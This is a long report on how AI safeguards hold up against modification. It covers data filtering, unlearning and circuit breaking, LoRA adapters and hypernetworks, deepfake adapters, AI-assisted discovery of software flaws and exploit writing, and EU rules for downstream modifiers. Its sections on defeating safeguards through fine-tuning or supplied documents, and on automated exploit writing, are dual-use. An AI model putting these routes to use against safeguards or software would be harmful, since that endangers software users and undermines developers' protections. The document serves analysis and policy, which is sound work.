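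In later experiments, all on smaller models, filtering also lasted longer than unlearning. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 325 steps of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on biology, while a model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 50. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one 30th, and both methods set the model back further as model size grew. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by repeatedly adjusting the weights during pre-training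 to make the model worse at the unwanted text. Undoing this took over 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, large datasets are expensive to filter and classifiers make mistakes. Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

### Giving the knowledge back

All of these attacks are meant to put knowledge back into the weights, but a user can also put it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the questions to the filtered and unfiltered models with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning a filtered model takes hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text, whereas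 a single abstract was enough for the model to answer the question based on it.

Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, did make the model fail even when the answer was in the prompt. But fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, and even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened it. No defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document.

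| Safeguard | Against fine-tuning | Against a supplied document | Against both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | strong | fails | fails |
| Circuit breaking | weak | strong | fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | strong | strong | fails |

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by argument a year before these experiments. The best possible unlearning would leave a model as if it had never trained on the forbidden material. But language models can learn from a prompt, so a user can explain the forbidden idea in terms the model still knows. For example, a model that has forgotten tigers but still knows about cats, size and stripes can reason about tigers again once a user tells it that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developer could remove its knowledge of stripes too, but then the model would no longer understand zebras. Shumailov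 and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs, and they expect those filters to be imperfect.

The argument is sound for ideas that a user can explain briefly to a model that knows the basics. How far it extends to a long and difficult project is an empirical question that *Deep Ignorance* only partly answers. O'Brien and colleagues designed their questions to be trivial for anyone who has the abstract, so the result mainly shows that a filtered model can still find answers in text it is given. It doesn't show that the model could notice an error in a procedure or fill a gap that no document covers. O'Brien and colleagues add that if harmful information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, so the model would add little. That is a fair point about looking up facts, but it is weaker when the model explains technical papers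 to someone who couldn't follow them alone.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) tested six unlearning methods on facts about invented authors. Unlike the ideal version in Shumailov and colleagues' argument, all six made the models worse at using the forgotten facts when the prompt contained them. Some reduced performance to almost nothing, with the model repeating meaningless fragments. Peng and colleagues treat this as a defect because they are thinking of copyrighted books and personal records that a user may legitimately supply. They added a term to the training objective that rewards correct use of supplied text, which restored performance almost completely while the facts stayed forgotten. A developer might prefer to keep the defect for dangerous knowledge, but unlearning is the kind of safeguard that fine-tuning removes fastest.

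Filtering therefore protects mainly against people who have neither the documents nor the means to fine-tune on them. The developer of an open-weight model can't control what people put in the prompt or stop them from training an adapter on the documents. A company that runs its own model can screen prompts and combine filtering with circuit breaking, since its customers can't freely alter the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could also keep sensitive material in a separate library that only trusted users can search. Such a company has to manage its data stores as carefully as its training data, because information removed from a model may survive in a document index, a cache or an agent's saved notes, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

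### Documents the testers never had

Asset gain comes from material that a model's testers could not obtain, so tests before release miss it. Most of the examples that Goemans and colleagues give, such as undisclosed software flaws and expertise in nuclear physics or stealth technology, come from governments. A company's unpublished research would also fit the definition.

The gain is hard to estimate because the people who test models usually don't hold the assets. Goemans and colleagues think it is difficult even to measure the present effect, let alone forecast it. A developer can run a joint test with a national security agency, but assets differ so much that testing one reveals little about the others. They cite a survey by Davidson and colleagues, which reports that specialised datasets have produced improvements equivalent to using 1,000 times more pre-training compute. That survey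 drew on published research, so the figure shows how much the right data can matter but not how much a secret archive would add.

Experiments on ordinary retrieval are also a poor guide to how much a classified archive would help a model. Singh and colleagues found that the larger models they tested gained 72% to 92% as much from searching text in the models' own training data as from searching new text. But the new text came from the same web collection, and much of it probably repeated information in the training data. A classified archive may contain facts that appear nowhere in the training data, and could help a great deal on a few questions and not at all on the rest.

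Few actors can obtain these assets, since their holders already guard them, often under secrecy laws. Asset gain therefore weakens pre-release testing only as a guide to what those few can do, whereas anyone can copy a published scaffold. The holders include states with the money and staff to exploit the assets, and Goemans and colleagues see growing partnerships between AI developers and national security institutions as a sign that governments will combine them with AI models. If a restricted file leaks, anyone can give it to a model, so protection also depends on controlling the data itself.

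## Adapters and conditioning modules

An adapter affects every request for as long as it stays loaded, whereas a retrieved document affects only the request it accompanies. An adapter can also add information to a model that is hard to put into a prompt, such as a person's writing style or face. Someone normally has to train the adapter, though on a far smaller scale than the base model. With newer methods, the user doesn't have to train it, because a second network generates the adapter from a text in under a second.

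### The LoRA update

Most of a model's weights belong to large tables of numbers called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in every matrix, which leaves a complete new copy of the model to store. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices, A and B. In the form that *Small Is Enough* (2026) gives, the matrix in use becomes

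W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Training changes only A and B. The rank r sets the size of the adapter, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W.

This W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, the adapter for it has

(16 × 4,096) + (4,096 × 16) = 131,072 weights,

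or one 128th as many. In return for the saving, the correction can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions instead of 4,096. That is enough for many narrow jobs, although *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, calls the mechanism behind it "far from clear".

A user can multiply out the correction once and add it to W, after which the model runs as fast as before. A company can instead keep one copy of the base model in memory and switch adapters for different tasks or customers. The system in *Small Is Enough* stores one adapter per user, which rewrites AI-edited text in that person's style. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) produced adapters of about 40 megabytes each for a model with 4 billion weights, which takes up about 8 gigabytes at the same precision.

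Training an adapter still means passing text through the whole model, so the cost depends mainly on the amount of text. For the 70-billion-weight model, 10 million tokens of examples would take at most

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

because the frozen weights need no updates of their own. That is less than a millionth of the model's training compute, and nowhere near the third at which the EU usually treats another company as the provider.

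### Deepfake adapters

Many people use cheap adapters with image models. A general image model can draw a convincing person, but usually not a particular private individual. An adapter trained on photographs of that individual adds the likeness. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models and adapters. From the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, users uploaded 34,439 of them, including almost 2,400 in December 2024. People downloaded these models 14.9 million times in total. Four-fifths of the models carried a LoRA tag.

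Many of the makers reported using as few as 20 images of a person, though some of the most popular models used about 200. One video tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a powerful consumer computer has. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from model descriptions and tutorials and did not check them by making deepfakes. Even an A100 chip running at full speed would perform only 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 15 minutes. The EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model is about 360,000 times as large.

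The study also examined more than 15,000 variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of these depicted women. None of the descriptions mentioned the subject's consent. One "Celebrity" model depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The totals exclude models shared privately or without the tag, and download counts don't measure how many images people made.

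A developer can test before release whether an image model draws famous people, but not for everyone whose photographs somebody might later collect. The base model and the adapter each supply part of the result, and in most of these cases different people made them.

### Combining adapters

Somebody who has one adapter for a character and another for an art style may want to use both. The simplest method is a weighted sum,

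W′ = W + w₁(α/r)B₁A₁ + w₂(α/r)B₂A₂,

where w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each adapter acts. This takes no training. Two adapters of rank 16 become, in effect, one of rank 32, so the combination grows with each addition.

Merging compresses several adapters into one of the original rank, which keeps the size fixed. The simplest method averages them. A refinement, TIES, discards the smallest changes, takes a majority vote on whether each number should rise or fall, and combines only the changes in the winning direction. Another refinement, DARE, drops some changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

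Routing keeps the adapters separate and chooses among them for each input, or for each part of an output. *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) does this for image models, which start from noise and repeatedly predict what noise to remove. It makes the prediction with the base model and with each adapter, and divides the results into small patches. In each patch, it gives the most weight to the adapter whose prediction differs most from the base model's. An adapter changes little outside its own subject, so a large difference suggests that its subject belongs in that patch.

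Adapters trained separately can interfere with each other because each was fitted to the base model alone. Within a single layer, their corrections add up. The second adapter applies its correction even to inputs meant for the first, so the next layer receives values that did not occur in either adapter's training. The discrepancy can grow over dozens of layers. Two adapters may also contain similar corrections that overshoot when added, or opposite ones that cancel. Averaging the corrections prevents the overshoot but weakens every adapter.

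In image generation, most earlier methods of combining adapters got worse as the number of adapters rose from two to five. On a measure of how well a picture matches its description, one merging method's score fell from 33.7 to 32.4, while the score of the routing method of Foteinopoulou and colleagues rose from 35.2 to 36.6. This measure is a poor guide to whether the characters and objects fit together. In a separate comparison, an AI model judged the pictures in pairs and chose the routing method over its closest rival 77% of the time. The routing method's drawback is that the software has to run every active adapter at each step.

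### Conditioning modules

Conditioning modules leave all the model's weights unchanged. To make a learned prefix, someone puts vectors (lists of numbers) in front of the input and adjusts them until the model gives the desired answers. The vectors don't have to correspond to real words, so a prefix can have effects that are hard to achieve with a written instruction.

A steering vector acts in the middle of the model. If h is the list of numbers that a layer passes on, the software replaces it with

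h′ = h + cv,

where v is the steering vector and c its strength. One way to find v is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude replies, and subtract the average internal numbers for one set from those for the other. This takes some runs of the model but no training. If c is too large, the output becomes incoherent. The user also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which the operator of a closed model has and its customers normally don't.

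ControlNet is an add-on for image models that controls the layout of a picture. Its developers copied part of an image model, trained the copy on pictures paired with outlines, depth maps or body poses, and connected it to the frozen original. The connection weights start at zero, so the module has no effect when training begins and gains influence gradually. A user can then supply a sketch for the model to follow. IP-Adapter works from a reference picture. An image encoder turns the picture into a few vectors, and extra layers let the model use these alongside the text prompt.

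Once someone has trained such a module, others can use it without training anything themselves. A LoRA for a new art style needs its own set of pictures and training run, whereas an IP-Adapter user supplies one picture when generating an image. Hypernetworks make something similar possible for LoRA.

### Adapters written by another network

A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another network. According to *PRISP* (2026), Text-to-LoRA turns a plain description of a task into the matrices A and B for each layer. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to whole documents. The frozen base model first reads the document, and the hypernetwork uses the activations from each layer to produce a rank-8 adapter for that layer. The user can then load the adapter and ask questions without supplying the document again.

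To train the hypernetwork, Charakorn and colleagues recorded how the base model answered questions with a document in its prompt. They then adjusted the hypernetwork until the model gave similar answers with the generated adapter in place of the document. Developers can also train an adapter this way without a hypernetwork, but each document needs a separate training run. A trained hypernetwork generates an adapter in a single pass, in less than a second.

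For a long document, the software splits the text, makes an adapter for each part and stacks them, so the combined adapter's rank grows with the document's length. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in filler text. The base model could read about 8,000 tokens, but with stacked adapters it recalled the number almost every time from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. Recalling one number is much easier than understanding a long report. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model scored 82.5% as high with the generated adapters as it did with the passage in its prompt.

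*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also turns documents into adapters, and lets information pass between all the layers before the hypernetwork generates the weights. The paper scores answers by F1, which measures how closely the words match the correct answer, with a maximum of 100. On questions about web passages, the model scored 55.6 with a generated adapter and 69.4 with the passage in the prompt. An ordinary LoRA, trained on five conversations about each passage, scored 33.0. The LoRA took 29.3 seconds to train, while the generated adapter took 0.3 seconds to produce.

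Hypernetworks can convert written skills as well as facts. *LatentSkill* (2026) compares several methods on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. The table shows its results in ALFWorld's unfamiliar settings, alongside results from Liu and colleagues and a retest by Zhong and colleagues.

| Test | No text supplied | Text in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Generated adapter | Source |
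|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages (F1) | 23.2 | 69.4 | 33.0 | SHINE 55.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| SQuAD retest (F1) | 15.1 | 71.1 | – | Doc-to-LoRA 29.6, SHINE 35.2, CLIK 46.3 | Zhong and colleagues |
| ALFWorld (% success) | 47.0 | 56.0 | 51.5 | Text-to-LoRA 47.8, SHINE 61.2, LatentSkill 69.4 | *LatentSkill* |

Doc-to-LoRA's result looks much worse in the retest than the original 82.5%. Zhong and colleagues retrained the hypernetwork without the SQuAD questions that were in its original training data, and they asked for short answers. Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained 79% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 90% when the model read the passage, but they also contained many other words, which F1 penalises. The adapter apparently held much of the information, but the model had trouble giving it in the form requested. Even CLIK, the retesters' own design, did far worse than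 reading the passage.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also have done poorly partly because it had little data. The ALFWorld comparison used only 237 records of completed household tasks, while the LatentSkill hypernetwork had first trained on about 171,000 skill documents. A team with more examples of its task would probably get more from fine-tuning.

Supplying text in the prompt works best for facts, at least with present hypernetworks, but a generated adapter can work better for procedures. *Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with between 4 and 9 billion weights. On ALFWorld, adapters made from written skills raised success by 18 to 66 percentage points over putting the same skills in the prompt. The largest gain was for a model that succeeded on 24% of tasks with the skill in its prompt, which was worse than with no skill at all. The hypernetwork had also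 been trained on examples of skills in use, which the prompted models had not. On SkillEval, a test of skills in more realistic computer work, the gains were only 0.04 to 6.4 points. Larger models follow long instructions better, so they may have less to gain from adapters.

The weights in use change without the user doing any training, because someone else trained the hypernetwork earlier. The hypernetworks that Zhong and colleagues compared took between about 10,000 and 39,000 hours of chip time to train, all for one base model with 4 billion weights. If the chips were H100s running at half their peak speed, that would be roughly 2 × 10²² to 7 × 10²² FLOP. Converting another document adds almost no compute. A total of the user's training compute would therefore show no modification, even though the user is running different weights.

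Conversion also removes the original text from the prompt. *LatentSkill* presents this as a way to keep proprietary procedures private and save computation. A company that screens prompts would also have to screen documents before letting customers convert them.

### Combining generated adapters

A library of generated adapters would be more useful if a model could use several at once. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, tested this with adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE. They evaluated each combination on questions about two, five or ten SQuAD passages. Their own method combines the hypernetwork's intermediate results for the different passages, then generates the final weights as a single adapter of the usual size.

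| Method | Doc-to-LoRA: 2 passages | 5 | 10 | SHINE: 2 passages | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30.9 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average, with full rank | 24.1 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 24.7 |
| TIES | 43.7 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 19.4 |
| DARE | 18.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 23.8 |
| Latent Merger | 50.7 | 29.8 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

When each question had only its own passage's adapter, the F1 scores were 66.8 for Doc-to-LoRA and 56.8 for SHINE. Latent Merger lost less than the other methods, but at ten passages it kept only about a third of the Doc-to-LoRA score and half of the SHINE score. Liu and colleagues reported a score of 22.0 for SHINE's base model with no passage, in a slightly different test. By that standard, the simpler methods preserved almost nothing of ten passages.

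The scores of zero have a fairly simple explanation. Yang and colleagues measured how far the adapters for different passages push the weights in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.89 for SHINE, 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and close to 0 for ordinary fine-tuned adapters. If N adapters have the same size and an average similarity of s, their sum is larger than a single adapter by a factor of

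√(N + N(N − 1)s).

The sum of five SHINE adapters is 4.8 times the size of one, as is the sum of ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters, and in both cases the score fell to about zero. Rescaling the sum of ten adapters to the size of one brought the score back to 20.0 for Doc-to-LoRA and 21.7 for SHINE. The excess size therefore seems to explain the fall to zero, but most of the loss remains after correcting it. The sum of ten ordinary adapters would be only 3.2 times the size of one, so they might combine more safely, although the study did not combine any.

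These comparisons don't show how a combination performs against one adapter trained on all the passages together, an alternative that someone with enough time and computing power would consider. The nearest evidence is from *LatentSkill*, where one adapter trained on all the skills succeeded on 48% of unfamiliar household tasks and separate adapters for each skill succeeded on 50%, but that test loaded only one adapter at a time. Yang and colleagues tested only question answering and did not test contradictory passages. Adapters that work alone can fail completely when combined, so checking each one separately does not establish that the combination is safe.

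### Updating during use

A hypernetwork that can write an adapter in under a second can give an agent a new one between attempts at a task. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The agent tries a household task in ALFWorld. If it fails, a supervisor model reads the record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do next time. The supervisor can be a stronger model or another copy of the same one. The hypernetwork turns this feedback, the general instructions and some examples into a new adapter. The new adapter replaces the old one, the base weights stay the same, and the agent tries again.

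Across ALFWorld's familiar and unfamiliar settings, the system completed 64.7% of tasks on the first attempt and 92.7% within ten attempts. Part of that rise comes from having more attempts, but Reflexion, an earlier method that puts written feedback in the prompt, reached only 78.8% with the same limit. Conventional reinforcement learning reached 84.0%, and Wen and colleagues report that their method stays ahead when both get the same number of retries. With a stronger supervisor and a hypernetwork trained on that supervisor's records, the small agent reached 99.7%, the same as the far larger Qwen3.8-Max reached with Reflexion.

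The method still depends on earlier training. The hypernetwork from Doc-to-LoRA gave success rates near zero until the researchers trained it further on records of agents doing this kind of task. The agent also needs a signal when it fails, which a simulation provides automatically but many real jobs do not.

Improvements from one task can carry over to others. Wen and colleagues merged the adapters from one set of tasks into a single adapter and tried it on a different set from the same benchmark. It beat the system's usual first attempt at those tasks, so some of what the adapters contained was useful beyond the original tasks. Because only the adapter changes, the operator can save each version, test it again or return to an earlier one, but testing the base model before release doesn't cover any of those versions.

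## Model versus system in finding software flaws

Before an attacker can use a flaw in a program, someone has to choose which code to examine, notice the flaw, confirm that it is real, and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. In 2026 AI developers and security companies disagreed about how much of this work needs the strongest model and how much a good scaffold can do. The dispute began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix important software before others had similar tools.

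*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The scaffold was simple. One copy of the model ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Other copies each read the code in one file and ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and a final copy reviewed the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and uncovered a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings.

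### Finding the flaw

Within days, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this work lies in the system, not the model. Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws and so benefits if customers agree. For each of two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, AISLE extracted the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) containing the flaw and gave it to eight cheap models with some context and hints. Each model answered in a single request, without tools.

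All eight models found the first flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully explained it, and one other model partly explained it. A model's success on one flaw did little to predict its success on the other. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

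A test that AISLE added after a reader's challenge weakens the eight-out-of-eight result. AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repaired code as safe every time. Three models reported a flaw in the repaired code on all three attempts, so their success on the original does not show that they can tell safe code from unsafe code.

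AISLE had also done the searching in advance. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much this mattered in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave each of five models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, eight attempts at each flaw and told them only to find the vulnerability. When the models received the whole file, none of the 80 attempts fully identified either flaw. When they received only the function containing the flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw every time. Opus 4.6 also identified all three elements of the OpenBSD flaw once and two of them in its other seven attempts.

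The models were the same in both conditions, so narrowing the search made the difference. That supports Fort's view of what a scaffold can contribute. But Semgrep, like AISLE, already knew which function to choose, while a real scaffold has to find it among thousands. Neither company ran Mythos under the same conditions, so their tests can't show how much better it would have done.

If a model is cheap enough, a scaffold can examine all the code instead of choosing where to look. *System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches a course on such methods, describes a trial of AISLE's published scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models that each run on one consumer graphics card. Neither model reported the showcased flaw on the first pass. One misread the code on that pass but found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file. The other detected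 the flaw but discarded it after an inconclusive vote among its own checks, and the finding survived in 11 of 14 repeats. All the runs together cost about $12. Repetition made up for much of the models' unreliability, at least on the easier of the two flaws.

### Checking what the model reports

False alarms were the larger problem in that trial. The first scan produced 30 supposedly confirmed findings. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the showcased flaw. Then clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model had to work out whether an attacker could reach the code in question, which cut the list from 30 to 5. When given the correct finding separately, the new stage kept it in all five trials. A person still had to check the five remaining reports, which is a manageable number.

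A more reliable check is to run the program and see whether the supposed flaw has any effect. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that earlier models, which only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be practical. Scaffolds that let a model write and run its own tests reduced the false alarms, because the model could drop any suspected flaw it could not reproduce.

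Niels Provos, a security practitioner, built an open-source workflow around the same idea and described it in August 2026 on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. A coordinating agent keeps a journal of the investigation and sends other agents to form and test hypotheses. Provos began with the OpenBSD flaw, which he had introduced himself in 1998. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw by reading the code but did not produce a working demonstration. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 manually until it produced one, and used the experience to improve the workflow.

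Later searches needed much less help. Using GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, the workflow found a previously unknown flaw that had been in a widely used library for eighteen years. It then built a test that confirmed the flaw. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for the Anthropic models, but its lower price kept the cost close to Sonnet's $30. Provos is withholding the details until the library's maintainers have dealt with the flaw, so outsiders can't yet check the result.

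The results still depended on the model. GLM 5.1 was good enough to find and confirm a flaw, but a smaller model could not run the workflow at all, and Provos used the stronger Opus 4.7, with human guidance, to judge how serious the new flaw was. According to APNIC's account, the quality of the model "sets the floor" for what a workflow can extract.

### Writing the exploit

AISLE asked its models to discuss how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but not to build anything. Several gave sensible answers. None proposed the solution Mythos had used to overcome a practical obstacle, and AISLE did not test their alternatives.

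*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured this stage directly, using 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Each model received a description of the flaw and its official repair, so it did not have to find the flaw itself. Automatic checks recorded the model's progress from triggering the flaw to running code of its choice, which amounts to full takeover of the V8 process. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns of thinking and acting.

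In their main comparison, Lee and Brumley ran every model in the same minimal scaffold. In a second version, the scaffold also included guidance for the model, such as telling it to continue if it stopped early. They also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

| Model and scaffold | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8 | Full takeover | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
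| Mythos Preview, minimal | 37 of 41 | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, minimal | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| GLM 5.1, minimal | 13 | 3 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6, minimal | 16 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

Codex helped GPT-5.5 considerably in the middle of the process and cut the cost by four-fifths, but it added only one takeover, while replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos in the minimal scaffold added 18. Coaching halved the number of flaws that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited to gain some control. More time would probably not have closed the gap, because failed attempts stopped at widely varying points instead of clustering at the turn limit.

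Codex is a general programming tool, however, and nobody in this study built a scaffold specifically for exploits. The result shows that a good general-purpose scaffold did not substitute for a stronger model, but it leaves open what a specialised one could do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic researchers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), reports 21 takeovers for Mythos across the minimal and coached attempts combined. By then the public leaderboard listed two for GPT-5.5, both in its developer's scaffold.

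Mythos's lead was smaller on *ExploitGym*, a broader benchmark of 898 flaws, where it produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. That comparison used each developer's own scaffold and switched off some standard defences, which may have made the tasks easier for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced 15. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated that experiment with Mythos, it produced 181.

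### Firefox's repair counts

Mythos found 271 of the security flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release in April 2026. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in total that month, up from 60 to 70 in both February and March and 20 to 30 a month in 2025. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

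These counts don't isolate the model's contribution. Mozilla credits both better models and a much better scaffold, which its engineers had developed with Opus 4.6 before they had access to Mythos. They then swapped in Mythos and found that it improved detection, testing and explanation. Other models in the same scaffold accounted for about 37 more of April's repairs, but Mozilla has not published how much computation each model used. Mozilla also rarely builds exploits to confirm a flaw's severity, so it has not shown that each of the 271 repaired flaws could be used to take over a browser.

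Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar judgement from a wider set of evidence. It puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend on cyber benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing. For finding flaws, Epoch AI could not separate the effect of a better model from the effect of far higher spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos’ main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

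Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 configurations at finding one kind of website flaw. An open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run did better. The ranking is only weak evidence about the model itself, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and the product it tested was set up to look for many kinds of flaw.

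### How quickly others caught up

For at least some months, leading open-weight models remained unable to write exploits. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government study, tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 achieved no full takeovers, while the leading American models averaged 20 of 41. It was better at attacking a weakly defended network, and completed the 32-step exercise The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

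AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two slightly earlier open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. The same lag, counted from April, would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make as large a jump as Mythos did.

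Another closed model caught up within five months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that Astra had learned about the flaws in training, because they were already public, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. On that test Astra scored 39.0% and OpenAI's previous model 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The perfect score therefore probably overstates how reliably Astra can exploit an unfamiliar flaw, but the improvement over the previous model is large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found improvement in tests on real software and hardware. Scores on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, though Astra solved none in the most difficult group.

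OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its advanced hacking abilities to approved users. The published scores come from the less restricted version for those users, so they show what a second company could build, but ordinary customers may not get the same performance.

### What restricting one model delays

| Stage | What a scaffold supplied | Where a stronger model still helped | Likely delay from restricting Mythos |
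|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Ranking of files, or cheap scans of all of them | Unclear, for lack of a direct comparison | Short |
| Detecting | A narrower search and repeated attempts | Subtle flaws | Short for simple flaws, longer for subtle ones |
| Verifying | Test runs and extra checks | Fewer false alarms, better judgement of severity | Moderate |
| Exploiting | One or two takeovers for GPT-5.5 | Most of the measured gap | Longest |

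Withholding Mythos did little to stop other people from searching for flaws, because they could combine cheaper models with published scaffolds. It did more to delay automated exploit writing, which matters most for attackers who can't write exploits themselves. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit one evening and had a working one the next morning. The delay hinders skilled attackers less, since they can find a flaw with a cheap model and write the exploit by hand.

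The delay also affects flaws that developers have already repaired. ExploitBench gave every model the official repair, which attackers can often obtain too once a developer publishes it. A model that can turn a repair into an exploit therefore endangers everyone who has not installed the update. In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers expected models as capable as Mythos to be widely available within six to twelve months.

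How useful those months are depends on how quickly people repair software. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. When Anthropic announced Mythos, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found.

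## Who is responsible for a modified model or a system built on it

Niels Provos built his workflow for finding software flaws around models that other companies had trained. Most people who assemble AI systems work this way, so a rule aimed at the original developer may not cover the person who added the dangerous part. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who changes a general-purpose model may take on a provider's duties, depending mainly on how much training compute the change took. Someone who builds a system on such a model has duties that depend mainly on what the system is for. A capable general agent can fall outside both sets of rules.

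### The one-third rule

The Act recognises that people may turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when they become the new model's provider. The European Commission filled this gap in its 2025 guidelines. A "downstream modifier" is someone who changes a model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test for such a difference is

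compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

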